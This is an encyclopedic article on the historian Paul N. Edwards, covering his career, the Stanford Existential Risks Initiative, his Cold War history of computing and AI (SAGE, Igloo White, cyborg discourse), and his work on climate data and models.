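# Paul N. Edwards on Computing, Climate and Existential Risk

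## Edwards's career and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

Paul N. Edwards is a historian of science and technology who has written about computers in the Cold War, climate science and, more recently, how humanity might destroy itself. His two main books are *The Closed World* (1996), on how computers and American military strategy shaped each other, and *A Vast Machine* (2010), on the models and data behind our knowledge of the climate. In 2017 he joined Stanford University, where he and the epidemiologist Stephen Luby taught a course on human extinction and launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI).

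Edwards's view of AI risk is of interest because he is a historian who had studied other dangers first. He published on military AI in 1985 and then worked on climate change for about three decades, so he compares AI with nuclear war and global warming. He considers climate change a greater threat than rogue AI, and he regards the harm that AI already does as urgent.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would survive it. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

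### From military AI to climate science

Edwards went to college planning to become an astrophysicist but "got diverted into the humanities", he told the media scholar Alexander Monea in an interview (Monea and Edwards 2016, *An Archive for the Future*). He earned his first degree, in Language and Mind, from Wesleyan University in 1980. In 1988 he earned a doctorate from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in History of Consciousness, an interdisciplinary programme.

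By then he had been writing about military AI for three years. The earliest article in Edwards's *Curriculum Vitae* is "Are 'Intelligent Weapons' Feasible? DARPA's Billion-Dollar Bet", which appeared in The Nation, a political magazine, in February 1985. (DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency.) That year he also wrote a working paper on computers, psychology and the Second World War. In 1986 he published "Border Wars", on the science and politics of artificial intelligence, in the journal Radical America, and a working paper on AI and "high technology war". His historical overview of computers in weapons systems appeared as a chapter in the 1987 collection *Computers in Battle*. Judging by the titles, he was already treating computers, armies and theories of the mind as one subject. The phrase "the closed world" first appears in the title of a 1988 article, eight years before the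 book.

In those years Edwards traced ideas by following citations. He would start from a recent publication, look up the works it cited, then the works those cited, until he reached the origin of an idea. For his first book, this led him to the psychologist George Miller and the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory at Harvard, a small wartime laboratory that turned out to be very important. The method worked less well for climate science, because climate scientists adopted computers and e-mail early and left few traditional archives. Edwards therefore relied much more on talking to them and noting which events kept coming up.

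Edwards turned to climate change around 1990, by his own account. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), he said he had worked on the climate for thirty years, after an earlier period spent mainly on the role of computers in nuclear war. His work on the two subjects overlapped, since *The Closed World* and his first article in the journal Climatic Change both date from 1996.

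Edwards held several temporary posts before 1999. He was a visiting assistant professor at Cornell from 1990 to 1992, and from 1992 he taught at Stanford, for two years partly in the computer science department. According to *Paul N. Edwards*, a biography from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he moved in 1999 to the University of Michigan, where he founded a programme in science, technology and society and became a full professor of information and history. He returned to Stanford in 2017 as a CISAC fellow and later also directed the university's Program in Science, Technology and Society (STS).

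Soon after the move he became a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports supply the scientific basis for international climate negotiations. He was the first social scientist in that role in Working Group I, which assesses the physical science, according to CISAC's *Paul N. Edwards appointed as a lead author*. He served from 2018 to 2021 as one of 234 lead authors. He had already written about the IPCC's second assessment report and how its authors handled peer review, in 1997 and 2001, with his mentor, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider.

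This closeness to the scientists he studies is a possible weakness. Edwards himself told Monea that he worried about being captured by the outlook of his scientific colleagues because he liked them, and that he was not sure he had avoided it. He also said that he usually reads the beginning and end of a technical paper and follows the mathematics in the middle by intuition. He can then see what the argument is about and how it connects with other work, but he does not consider himself competent to evaluate it as a scientist.

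However, his trust in science predates his IPCC post. In the same interview, he recalled that some of his colleagues in the early 1990s thought they could debunk a scientific idea by showing that it was socially constructed. He found this politically irresponsible, and in most cases wrong, because science could seldom have reached completely different conclusions. In 2025, the Society for Social Studies of Science gave him the J.D. Bernal Prize, which CISAC's *Dr. Paul Edwards Awarded 2025 J.D. Bernal Prize* (2025) describes as the society's highest award. In his acceptance statement, in the society's *Bernal Prize 2025* (2025), he accused the American government of trying to cripple the country's science and called on fellow scholars to defend it. He wrote that criticism of science is valuable for improving science and is not a contest among critics.

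In 2016 Edwards said he tells his students that nobody can write very good history of anything less than twenty years old, because it is too early to know what was important. His example was Facebook, which people were treating as permanent and which he thought might easily fade within a decade. Today's language models are far younger than twenty years, so by his own rule he speaks about them as a well-informed observer, and his authority as a historian applies to the older patterns he sees in them. He does think such patterns last. For example, he described the drone warfare of the Obama years as the latest version of a system the American military had conceived in the 1950s.

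### The founding of SERI

The initiative grew out of an e-mail Luby sent Edwards in the summer of 2017, when Stanford had hired Edwards but he was still in Michigan. Luby, whom he had never met, asked whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards recalled in The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020) that he accepted within half an hour. Luby had come to the subject differently from Edwards. He grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, the site of an air command base that Soviet missiles were likely to hit, and later became an epidemiologist. They first taught the course, "Preventing Human Extinction" or THINK 65, in the spring of 2019. In its second year it had about 100 students.

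Interest in the course drew the attention of effective altruists, followers of a philosophy and movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. They often choose their careers accordingly. Many also hold some form of longtermism, the view that making the long-run future go well is among the most important moral priorities today. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism and one of SERI's student organisers, told The Stanford Daily that people who care about how the future goes will want to prevent extinction and the permanent downfall of civilisation.

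SERI began on 15 May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Luby and Edwards led it together. It was based at the Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford's institute for international studies, and its partners were the STS programme, CISAC, Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruists.

SERI's field was global catastrophic risks, by which its founders meant threats that could destroy civilisation or end the species. This is close to what others call existential risk. Because of this narrow definition, Luby and Edwards taught lessons from COVID-19 in their spring 2020 course but did not count it among the risks that concerned them. Luby's standard for a worst case short of extinction was a world that had lost its science and its art and had no hope of recovery. A pandemic that killed millions would fit the broader definition of a global catastrophe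 much better. The STS programme's new track for students, "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", did cover smaller disasters, including genocide and a large earthquake in the Bay Area.

### Money and students

Most of SERI's known funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, which approached Luby after the course had started. Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant of $250,000 to Stanford for student research and a speaker series. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, which apparently describes the same grant, dates it to December 2019, five months before the launch. A second grant, of $1.5 million over two years, followed in January 2021 and also covered student fellowships, career development and faculty support. According to the EA Forum, Effective Altruism Funds had also given $60,000 and the Survival and Flourishing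 Fund $125,000 by June 2022. These grants total a little over $1.9 million.

In *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (about 2021), Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, told prospective donors that Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford and lived on grants and gifts. A donation of $100,000 a year would pay part of his salary, and a similar sum would support a postdoctoral fellow. Founders Pledge recommended SERI because it could build up an academic field and bring young people into it, but admitted that the results would be slow, diffuse and hard to measure. Its endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks because Founders Pledge drew on Open Philanthropy's research and had received Open Philanthropy grants.

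The donors' money went mainly to a research programme for students. In the first summer SERI planned to fund between 10 and 20 undergraduate projects with a stipend of $7,500 each. The programme ran remotely for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August 2020, and each student worked with a mentor on a risk the student had proposed to investigate. Jeyapragasan reported scores of detailed applications on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change. SERI later ran the summer programme jointly with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Projects included a study of the nuclear hotline and forecasts of AI "takeoff" speeds, or how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far greater ability.

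### Conferences and symposia

SERI held its first conference in April 2021. The speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia.

The third conference, in April 2023, was about how one risk can amplify or diminish another, and how several together can produce a danger larger than the sum of its parts. For example, a failed harvest might set off a war between two nuclear powers. Edwards edited the proceedings with two SERI colleagues. The summary in Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards (2023), *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, singles out the possibility that a chain of "merely" catastrophic events could endanger human survival. If so, the line between catastrophic and existential risk is less sharp than the definitions suggest, and a danger such as climate change can count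 as existential without being able to kill everyone by itself. According to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, the organisers also put the ethics of "radical longtermism" on the agenda, so the philosophy of some of SERI's own supporters was open to debate.

Another conference followed in 2024, and its proceedings are in the publication list of the Luby Lab's *Existential Risks*. The list also includes several papers on military AI from that year, including one on the danger that language models might escalate conflicts if governments used them for military and diplomatic decisions. Researchers around SERI were now writing about the subject of Edwards's first article, published almost forty years earlier.

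Since 2025 the annual meeting has been called a symposium. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative devoted that year's event, on 4 April, to risks that arise where global problems meet the policies designed to mitigate them. The 2026 symposium, on 3 April, was about emerging technologies. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists an opening talk by Russell, two 45-minute sessions on AI (one on geopolitics and one on effects on society), two sessions on biodefence, one on weapons of mass destruction, and half an hour on energy and the environment combined. This emphasis differs from that of the first summer, when climate change was the students' favourite topic, and from Edwards's own order of concerns, though a single day's schedule proves little about SERI's priorities.

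### Edwards's present role

Edwards has since left Stanford. The Stanford STS Program's newsletter, *The Wire* (5 November 2025), announced that he was retiring and would become Distinguished Professor at the Wits Institute for Social and Economic Research in Johannesburg. Thomas Mullaney, a historian of technology and of China, was to succeed him as director of the STS programme in January 2026. Edwards had previously worked in South Africa, spending 2003–04 at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, and has published on technology and politics under apartheid.

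The announcement did not mention SERI, and no public source settles whether he still co-directs it. Two Stanford pages give him the title: his Stanford University profile (*Paul Edwards*) and the list of affiliated faculty in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People*. Both also call him director of the STS programme, a post he has given up, so they are out of date on at least one point. The evidence that he has stepped down from SERI is no stronger. CISAC's programme for the April 2026 symposium has Luby closing the day on behalf of SERI and does not mention Edwards, but a co-director who has moved to Johannesburg could easily miss a one-day meeting in California. SERI's own version of the programme names neither man.

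## How the Cold War shaped computers and artificial intelligence

Edwards's work on computers starts from the premise that social choices shape computers just as computers shape society, which he argued in his chapter "From 'Impact' to Social Process" (1994). In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers often asked what "impact" computers would have on an office or a school, as though the machines arrived ready-made and people had to adjust. But people decide which machines to pay for and what those machines should do well, and a historian who starts with the finished machine misses those decisions.

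*The Closed World* applies this premise to the United States in the Cold War. Edwards argued that the politics of the period "became embedded in the machines", sometimes down to their technical design, and that the machines helped make those politics possible. Stephen Talbott (1997) quoted this and many other passages in NETFUTURE, a newsletter on technology and responsibility.

### The closed world

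Edwards defines a closed world as "a radically bounded scene of conflict", in which every thought and action leads back to one central struggle. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995) he says he took the term from Sherman Hawkins, a critic who used it for Shakespeare plays set inside a castle or a walled city, where the typical action is a siege. The opposite is the "green world" of a play like *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, an open forest where magic and nature override human reasoning.

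American foreign policy after 1947 rested on containment, the doctrine of holding communism within its existing borders. In *Eindämmung*, a German summary of the book, Edwards describes three enclosures in this doctrine. The first was the communist countries, a closed society that American power had to hold in. The second was the capitalist countries, which needed a shield against Soviet attack. The third was the whole globe, where a war in Asia and a blacklist in Hollywood were part of the same struggle.

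Computers were tools in this world, used to process radar signals and guide missiles. They were also metaphors that encouraged people to see a war, or a mind, as a system that calculation could control. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, also calls them "political icons". By this Edwards means that computers stood for total oversight and rational solutions to messy problems, whether or not they delivered either.

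Nuclear weapons made simulation especially important because nobody could practise a nuclear war. Planners relied on games, statistics and computer models, and Edwards observed that the numerical results looked certain even when the assumptions behind them were guesses. The operators trained on the same screens they would use in a real war. In a review of the book, the journalist Gary Flood (1997) recounted how this nearly led to disaster in 1979. The computers of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, reported a Soviet missile attack, and American forces began preparing to retaliate before officers found a training tape still mounted on one of the drives.

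### The SAGE air-defence system

Edwards's main example is SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computers that the US Air Force built to defend the country against Soviet bombers. It grew out of a flight simulator that the Navy began paying for in 1944 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the engineer Jay Forrester led the project. The first design used an analogue computer, which represents quantities by something physical such as a voltage. In 1946 Forrester abandoned this design and set out to build Whirlwind, a general-purpose digital computer that would run the simulator among other uses. Whirlwind had to work in real time because a simulator has to respond to the pilot at once. Most people in the field then thought of digital computers as giant calculators that worked through a stack of problems.

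By 1948 Whirlwind had become very expensive and the Navy was threatening to withdraw. Forrester's team hurriedly wrote a 15-year, $2 billion plan for military computing, covering air defence, air traffic, communications and logistics. The simulator dropped out of the project. The engineers had looked for a military purpose before the military asked them for one. Edwards thinks this was typical. He writes that civilians pushed the use of computers for military problems more often than military planners did, in a passage of the book that a programmer read aloud on the podcast The Cache Flush (2023).

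The Air Force at first had little interest in defence. Experts thought that even the best system would stop no more than 30% of attacking aircraft, and even 90% would have been too few against atomic bombs. The Air Force planned instead to strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and the public wanted protection. That December the Air Force set up a committee under George Valley, an MIT professor, who saw that air defence was largely a problem of calculation. It required combining the readings of many radars to work out each aircraft's position and speed. A month later Valley heard about the Whirlwind computer project. His first impression was poor, but he had unlimited funding from the Air Force, and the project survived.

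SAGE divided the country into 23 sectors, each with its own control centre. The work of a centre went roughly as follows:

1. Radar stations sent their readings to the centre in digital form. Weather reports, flight plans and news of the state of air bases and missiles came in as well, some of it by telephone or teleprinter.
2. The computer tracked every aircraft in the sector, separated friendly from unknown ones and showed them on a schematic map.
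3. Operators watched the map, marked points on the screen with light guns and decided whether to act.
4. The computer worked out an interception course and sent it to the fighters, which flew themselves close to the target unless the pilot took over.

Each centre filled a windowless four-storey building with concrete walls two metres thick and its own power plant. The computer weighed 270 tons, contained about 58,000 vacuum tubes and had a complete duplicate in case it failed. The first centre opened in 1958 and the last sectors were ready in 1961. Edwards puts the total cost at $5–12 billion, or $40–90 billion in 2011 prices.

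SAGE probably could not have stopped a serious attack. It never worked very well, and an enemy could easily have jammed it. By the time it was complete, intercontinental missiles had made it obsolete. Most of its centres were above ground on bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, where they would have been among the first targets. Edwards concludes from these locations that the Air Force did not need the warning, because it planned to attack first and use SAGE against a weak counterattack. The secret war plans make this plausible, but it is not the only possible conclusion, as he claims, because building on existing bases may have been cheaper.

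Edwards nevertheless thinks that SAGE worked in other ways. It trained the largest single group of programmers of the 1950s, and former staff founded several computer companies, including Digital Equipment Corporation. Flood lists magnetic core memory, some of the first modems and the first computer networks among the project's inventions. IBM, which built the computers, earned about $500 million from SAGE in the 1950s, according to Edwards. Flood gives 56 computers at $30 million each, or almost $1.7 billion, so the two totals must measure different things. Edwards considers the expertise IBM gained decisive for its lead in the world market in the 1960s.

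The Air Force also used SAGE as the model for at least 25 later command systems, one of which let officials in Washington direct air strikes in Vietnam. Edwards thinks SAGE's most important effect was on people's feelings. Even an illusory shield, he argues, gave the impression that somebody was doing something about the bomb and made people feel less helpless. His evidence in *Eindämmung* is that the idea of a shield kept coming back, above all in President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile-defence programme of 1983. This shows that the idea appealed to politicians, but it is weak evidence that SAGE reassured the public.

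### The electronic battlefield in Vietnam

Edwards opens the book with Operation Igloo White, which tested the same approach in a real war. From 1967 to 1972 the Air Force scattered sensors that looked like twigs and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through southern Laos. The sensors could detect engine noise, body heat and urine. Their signals went to a computer centre in Thailand, where a moving vehicle appeared as a white "worm" on a map. The computers worked out its course and radioed a map square to jets overhead, whose own computers guided them there. The centre could also release the bombs. The process usually took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target.

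The operation cost nearly $1 billion a year. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, but a 1971 Senate report noted that the previous year's claims exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Daytime flights rarely found the wrecks. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks. The operation made refugees of 13,000 civilians, and the Americans lost between 300 and 400 aircraft. In 1972 the communists were still able to launch a large tank and artillery offensive in South Vietnam.

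The offensive does not prove that the bombing had no effect, because nobody knows how many more supplies would have arrived without it. The truck figures are better evidence for Edwards, because he is mainly interested in the gap between the success officials reported and what independent observers found. Control room staff counted what their screens showed, which the enemy could influence. Writing about SAGE, Edwards called the closed world "a leaky container, constantly patched and repatched", which describes Igloo White at least as well.

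### Minds as information processors

The other half of Edwards's history is about how scientists came to describe the mind as a kind of computer. He traces this to practical problems of the Second World War. Aircraft and tanks were so loud that their crews could hardly understand orders, and anti-aircraft gunners had to hit planes that flew too fast for them. Psychologists began to study soldiers as components of a larger machine and to measure how reliably messages passed through them.

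The Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory at Harvard, to which Edwards had traced many citations, was a centre of this research. George Miller worked there on speech in noise and on how to jam speech. After the war he took up the new mathematical theory of information, which measures how much uncertainty a message removes, regardless of its meaning. The same mathematics therefore applies to a telephone line and to a person listening on it. Miller used it to study how much a person can take in and remember at once, work that became one of the starting points of cognitive psychology.

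During World War II, the mathematician Norbert Wiener tried to predict the flight of an enemy plane by treating pilot and aircraft as a single mechanism. In an interview with Sina Najafi for the magazine Cabinet, the historian Peter Galison said that Wiener gradually came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy's mind, and then of human feedback systems in general. Wiener called the resulting science cybernetics. Galison's account supports Edwards on an important point, because Wiener's theory of mind drew its ideas as well as its funding from work on a weapons problem.

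J.C.R. Licklider's career connects these stories. He worked at the Harvard laboratory during the war and later advised on the human side of SAGE. In 1960 he published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a paper about people and computers thinking together, and two years later he took charge of computer research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). For more than two decades ARPA provided as much as 80% of the annual funding for artificial intelligence, which then had almost no commercial use.

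Edwards calls the result cyborg discourse, meaning the language and practices that treat minds as information processors, comparable to machines and joined with them. In 1950 the computer pioneer Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Edwards thought this prediction more profound than the famous test of machine intelligence in the same paper, and by the late 1980s he could point to the everyday use of "smart weapons" and "expert systems". According to the summary in CiNii's library record for *The closed world*, the political effect of such language was to help fit people into the military's very complex systems.

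The AI laboratory also paralleled the war room. AI researchers of the period often built "microworlds", small artificial settings, such as a table of toy blocks, whose objects and rules could all be represented in a program. Edwards described the minds they designed as "miniature closed worlds". He found both themes in the film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer becomes intelligent and starts a nuclear war because it regards all humans as the enemy.

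### Objections and reviews

Military money explains much of the speed of early computer development. Edwards relies on the economist Kenneth Flamm, whose chapter *Military Roots* covers the same history. Flamm estimated that in 1950 the federal government spent $15 million to $20 million on computer development, most of it military, while industry spent less than $5 million. From 1949 to 1959 the main computer companies still got an average of 59% of their research funding from the government. IBM paid for its first production computer itself, but only after 18 defence customers had signed letters of intent.

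There is a strong case that military money also explains the ideas behind real-time computing, which came directly from the simulator and air defence. The case is weaker for AI. ARPA began supporting AI in the early 1960s, after Turing's paper and the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. Flood credits the Navy with funding that conference, but the main grant came from the Rockefeller Foundation. However, Allen Newell, who presented one of the first AI programs there, worked at RAND, the Air Force's think tank, and had earlier helped to simulate an air-defence centre. Military work seems to have given some founders of AI their problems and their first computers, but the idea of a thinking machine did not depend on it.

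Talbott admired the book but raised a related objection. Mathematicians and logicians had built precise, self-contained worlds of symbols long before SAGE, and he thought modern people already lived inside their own abstractions. If he is right, this habit of thought is older than the Cold War, which gave it a great deal of money and some dangerous equipment.

Another problem is that Edwards uses the word "discourse" for metaphors and beliefs and also for the policies and technologies that go with them. If SAGE is part of closed-world discourse, that discourse cannot also be the reason the Air Force built SAGE. Edwards's best reply is that the obvious alternative explanation, that the military paid for computers because they were useful, fails too. He argues that it reads later knowledge into the past, since around 1950 nobody had shown that computers would be useful. He cites a 1969 speech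 in which General Westmoreland, the former American commander in Vietnam, looked forward to an army built around automatic data processing. Edwards reads the speech as a vision of technological utopia, not a statement of practical need.

However, a shared vision is only one possible motive, alongside fear after the Soviet bomb and the interests of MIT and IBM. Flood saw SAGE as a huge research binge at the taxpayer's expense and thought readers could accept or reject Edwards's larger thesis. A comparison with the Soviet Union would help test that thesis, because it also built computers for air and missile defence but had a different political language. Edwards's evidence is almost entirely American, so it supports the closed world as a description of why these projects looked sensible to the people who approved them, but is much weaker evidence that it caused them.

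Pickering (1996) reviewed the book for Isis, a leading journal in the history of science, in the year it came out. In a review of *Prefiguring Cyberculture*, a later collection of essays, the media historian Fred Turner called it one of the two most important studies of computing and culture of the 1990s. In "Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers" (1998), the historian Roy Rosenzweig used Edwards's concept of the Cold War's closed world to explain only part of the Internet's origins. He argued that the Internet also had roots in the open, decentralised culture of the 1960s protest movements.

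In 1998, the journal Minds and Machines printed a three-part dispute that began with a six-page review, Weiss (1998), *Paul N. Edwards, The Closed World*. Edwards answered in *Bark Worse Than Bite* (1998), whose title suggests that he found the review harsher in tone than in substance. The reply's few references include Licklider's paper on symbiosis. Weiss ended the exchange with a two-page rebuttal, "Visible Improvement", according to the contents list in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

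### Later studies of military AI

Lucy Suchman (2022), an anthropologist of technology, makes the fullest recent use of the concept in *Imaginaries of omniscience*. She takes from Edwards the picture of a dome of technological oversight over the globe, and his account of Igloo White as a fantasy of controlling a battlefield from a safe distance. She argues that the fantasy has survived so many disappointments because the military treats each failure as a lack of information. More sensors then produce more data than anyone can read, and AI becomes the promised way to "reclose" the world.

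Suchman's main case is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to link sensors and weapons across all the armed services and use AI to help commanders find and hit targets. It resembles SAGE on a larger scale. She also examines the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat that an American fighter pilot devised and that military planners now apply to AI. She objects that such models take the target as given. A weapon may hit the person it is aimed at even though the decision that this person was an enemy rested on poor evidence. Suchman relies heavily on doctrine and officials' speeches, which are better evidence of what officials hoped for than of how the systems perform. AI has also improved enormously since 2022, so her doubts about what the software can recognise are more dated than her question about who counts as a target.

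In an interview listed as AI Now Institute's *What is AI Part 2*, Suchman described the same kind of enclosure in civilian life. Engineers arrange a factory or warehouse to suit robots, and people do the work the robots can't. The institute recommends *The Closed World* as further reading.

Other researchers have pursued Edwards's questions without necessarily starting from his book. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They found that calls for "basic" research still drew academics into military aims. In its calls, the Pentagon tended to praise existing technology and then name a remaining problem to justify more money. It also adapted the calls to what researchers wanted to study, so the influence ran both ways. Edwards had found much the same relationship at MIT in the 1940s.

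*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) builds on Galison's account of Wiener's wartime work on prediction and traces today's language models back to that work. It also complicates this kind of history by showing that a theory with a military origin can acquire other purposes, even for its author. After the war, Wiener tried to turn public attention towards civilian uses of his research. The preface to a 1964 reprint of his wartime monograph presented it as a contribution to communication systems and did not mention missiles.

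Edwards returned to the subject in a talk at the Politecnico di Torino on 7 May 2026. He recalled that the Pentagon's big attempt to put AI into weapons had fizzled in the 1980s, but said that it had set directions for systems now in use. He left open whether the argument of *The Closed World* applies to military AI today. The reading list for the talk includes Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's "Prediction and Judgment" (2022), which argues that AI makes people more important in war because machines can supply predictions but people still have to judge what to do with them.

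## Climate models, nuclear weapons research and global knowledge

In *The Closed World*, Edwards was suspicious of simulations, partly because planners could never check a model of nuclear war against a real war. He is much less critical of climate models. In *A Vast Machine* (2010), he argues that everything we know about the world's climate comes through computer models, and that we still know beyond reasonable doubt that the planet is warming.

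Edwards argues in the book that waiting will not produce global temperature data that are free of models. No instrument measures the temperature of the whole Earth, so scientists need a model to work it out from scattered readings. He was answering a familiar complaint that global warming is only a prediction and that sensible people should wait for real data. The physicist Freeman Dyson told an interviewer in 2009 that climate researchers forget that their models "are only models".

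### From one thermometer to a global record

A knowledge infrastructure is the lasting network of people, instruments and institutions that produces, shares and maintains knowledge of some part of the world. The one for climate includes weather stations, ships, balloons, satellites, archives, computing centres and the IPCC. Much of it predates concern about global warming. Countries began to organise weather observation internationally in the 1850s, and good records of the air high above the ground start in the 1950s.

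Edwards splits the work into "making global data", or collecting measurements from everywhere, and "making data global", or turning them into one consistent picture. The second is harder. Suppose a weather station moved in 1950 from a town roof to an airfield, where the air is half a degree cooler. Its record now shows a cooling that never happened. Researchers look for the date of the move in old logbooks and compare the station with nearby stations that did not move. If those stations show no drop, the researchers adjust the record from before or after the move by half a degree. They make similar corrections for changes in thermometers and observing hours.

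Correcting old weather records depends on someone having kept information about the instruments used. Libraries routinely threw away old editions of the World Meteorological Organization's Publication 47, which lists ships and their instruments. Researchers later recovered some of these editions and used them to correct weather records from the sea.

The simplest way to get a global figure from the corrected readings is to average them over a grid covering the Earth. A more elaborate way uses a weather model. A forecasting centre already has a forecast for the present moment, made a few hours earlier, and its "data assimilation" software compares each new observation with it. In the simplest case the software calculates:

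best estimate = forecast + w × (observation − forecast)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the observation is more reliable. If the forecast is 14°C, the thermometer shows 16°C and w is 0.25, the estimate is 14.5°C. The model then spreads the correction to nearby places without instruments, keeping temperature, pressure and wind physically consistent. If the reading is very far from the forecast, the software may reject it, since the thermometer may be broken or someone may have mistyped the number.

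Researchers can also run decades of old observations through one modern system. This process, called reanalysis, produces a continuous record of the world's past weather, with a value for every point on the grid.

Edwards explained in Rorotoko's *A Vast Machine* (2011), a series of short pieces about the book, that the model calculates most of the values in a modern forecast, and instruments supply the rest. Elsewhere he has put the share from instruments at about a tenth.

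### Data-laden models and model-filtered data

Edwards used both phrases in the title of a 1999 article. "Model-filtered data" are observations that have undergone the kind of processing just described. Satellite measurements need even more processing, because most satellite instruments measure radiation at the top of the atmosphere, and scientists have to calculate which temperatures and humidities below would have produced it.

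"Data-laden models" are simulations that contain observations as well as theory. A climate model calculates the movement of air from the laws of physics, but clouds are usually smaller than one cell of the model's grid, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas and adjust some of the numbers until the results resemble the real atmosphere. The models have also become much more comprehensive. The meteorologist Norman Phillips ran the first computerised model of the global circulation in 1955 on a machine with one kilobyte of memory, according to Danny Reviews' *A Vast Machine*. *History of climate modeling* (Edwards, 2011) describes how most of the effort since the 1990s has gone into models that join the atmosphere to the rest of the climate system.

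Both phrases fit machine-learned weather models unusually well. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned to forecast from 39 years of ERA5, a European reanalysis, without being given the equations of fluid motion. The ERA5 data had already been filtered through a model, so GraphCast has probably learned ERA5's errors.

### Can data shaped by models test models?

A sceptic can object that testing climate models against data is circular. If models have shaped the data, a climate model that matches the data may only be consistent with other models. In the mid-1990s, opponents of climate policy argued that "sound science" required incontrovertible proof from observations, and that models could not provide it.

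Edwards answers that no science of the whole planet could meet this demand, and that the record has survived constant checking. Climate scientists keep going back over old measurements to find out how they were made and what might be wrong with them, a practice he calls infrastructural inversion. In an interview quoted by the American Meteorological Society, he said they take the weather infrastructure and "flip it on its head". Each round of corrections changes the record, but the versions "shimmer" around the same trend, which in 2010 was a warming of about 0.75°C since 1900 and has risen a good deal since. Edwards thinks the chance that a future version will show no warming is vanishingly small.

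The first answer shows that the sceptic is asking for something impossible, but not that model-filtered data are reliable. A stubborn sceptic could conclude that we know less than we think. The agreement between versions is better evidence, but many of them use the same stations and would share any fault in them. In 2013, Gilbert Compo and colleagues made a stronger check by running a reanalysis without any thermometer readings from land. They used air pressure, sea-surface temperature and sea ice, and still found that the land had warmed much as the station records show.

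Edwards uses the word "model" for corrections to station records, for reanalysis and for simulations of the future, which makes testing climate models against data look more circular than it is. Correcting for a station's move assumes nothing about carbon dioxide, so the corrected record can fairly test a climate model. Reanalysis is a harder case because it uses a weather model with the same basic structure as a climate model. Where observations are sparse, that weather model determines most of the result. Edwards told Rorotoko that reanalyses were still less accurate than the conventional climate record, though far more detailed.

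His reply therefore works well for long-term surface warming, less well for, say, the winds high above the Southern Ocean in 1950, and less well still for the future. When he wrote, the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by between 2 and 4.5°C, a wide range, and he accepted that some of the models' problems may never be solved.

Edwards credits blogs such as Climate Audit, where outsiders do their own checking, with sometimes raising points that mainstream scientists took up and verified. But he also thinks such blogs make it much harder for journalists and the public to tell experts from pretenders.

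### The dispute over the 1995 IPCC report

After the IPCC published its second assessment report in the spring of 1996, a bitter argument broke out over who may check and change the science. The report's eighth chapter addressed whether scientists could detect a human influence on the climate. In *Broad Consensus or "Scientific Cleansing"?* (1997), Edwards and his mentor Stephen Schneider examined the campaign against the chapter by several dissenting scientists and the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group.

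The chapter's lead authors had changed the text after the working group formally accepted it at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995. The coalition compared the draft of 9 October with the published chapter and, according to Physics Today, complained in a nine-page analysis that the changes obscured or deleted passages casting serious doubt on whether scientists could yet attribute climate change to human activity. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made the same accusation in the press.

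Edwards and Schneider argued that the authors had revised the chapter in response to comments, including those made in Madrid, and that this is what peer review is for. But revisions that follow the rules can still bias the text. The critics' collection *A Major Deception on Global Warming* quotes a Nature editorial that found some evidence of "a subtle shift" towards arguments that suited the report's conclusions. Schneider was also hardly neutral, since he was a prominent climate scientist who took part in the IPCC's work. Later assessments have firmly supported the chapter's main conclusion, but they do not show whether the editing in 1995 was fair.

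Edwards returned to the subject after serving as an IPCC author. In *Peer Review*, he describes how journals keep weak material out of the assessments. The physical science volume of the sixth assessment cited more than 14,000 publications, and some reviewers still tried to submit blogs and private "audits". Anyone who claims expertise can now review a draft, and the IPCC publishes every comment along with the authors' response. An outsider can therefore trace why a passage changed, which was much harder in 1996.

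### Why climate became a global subject

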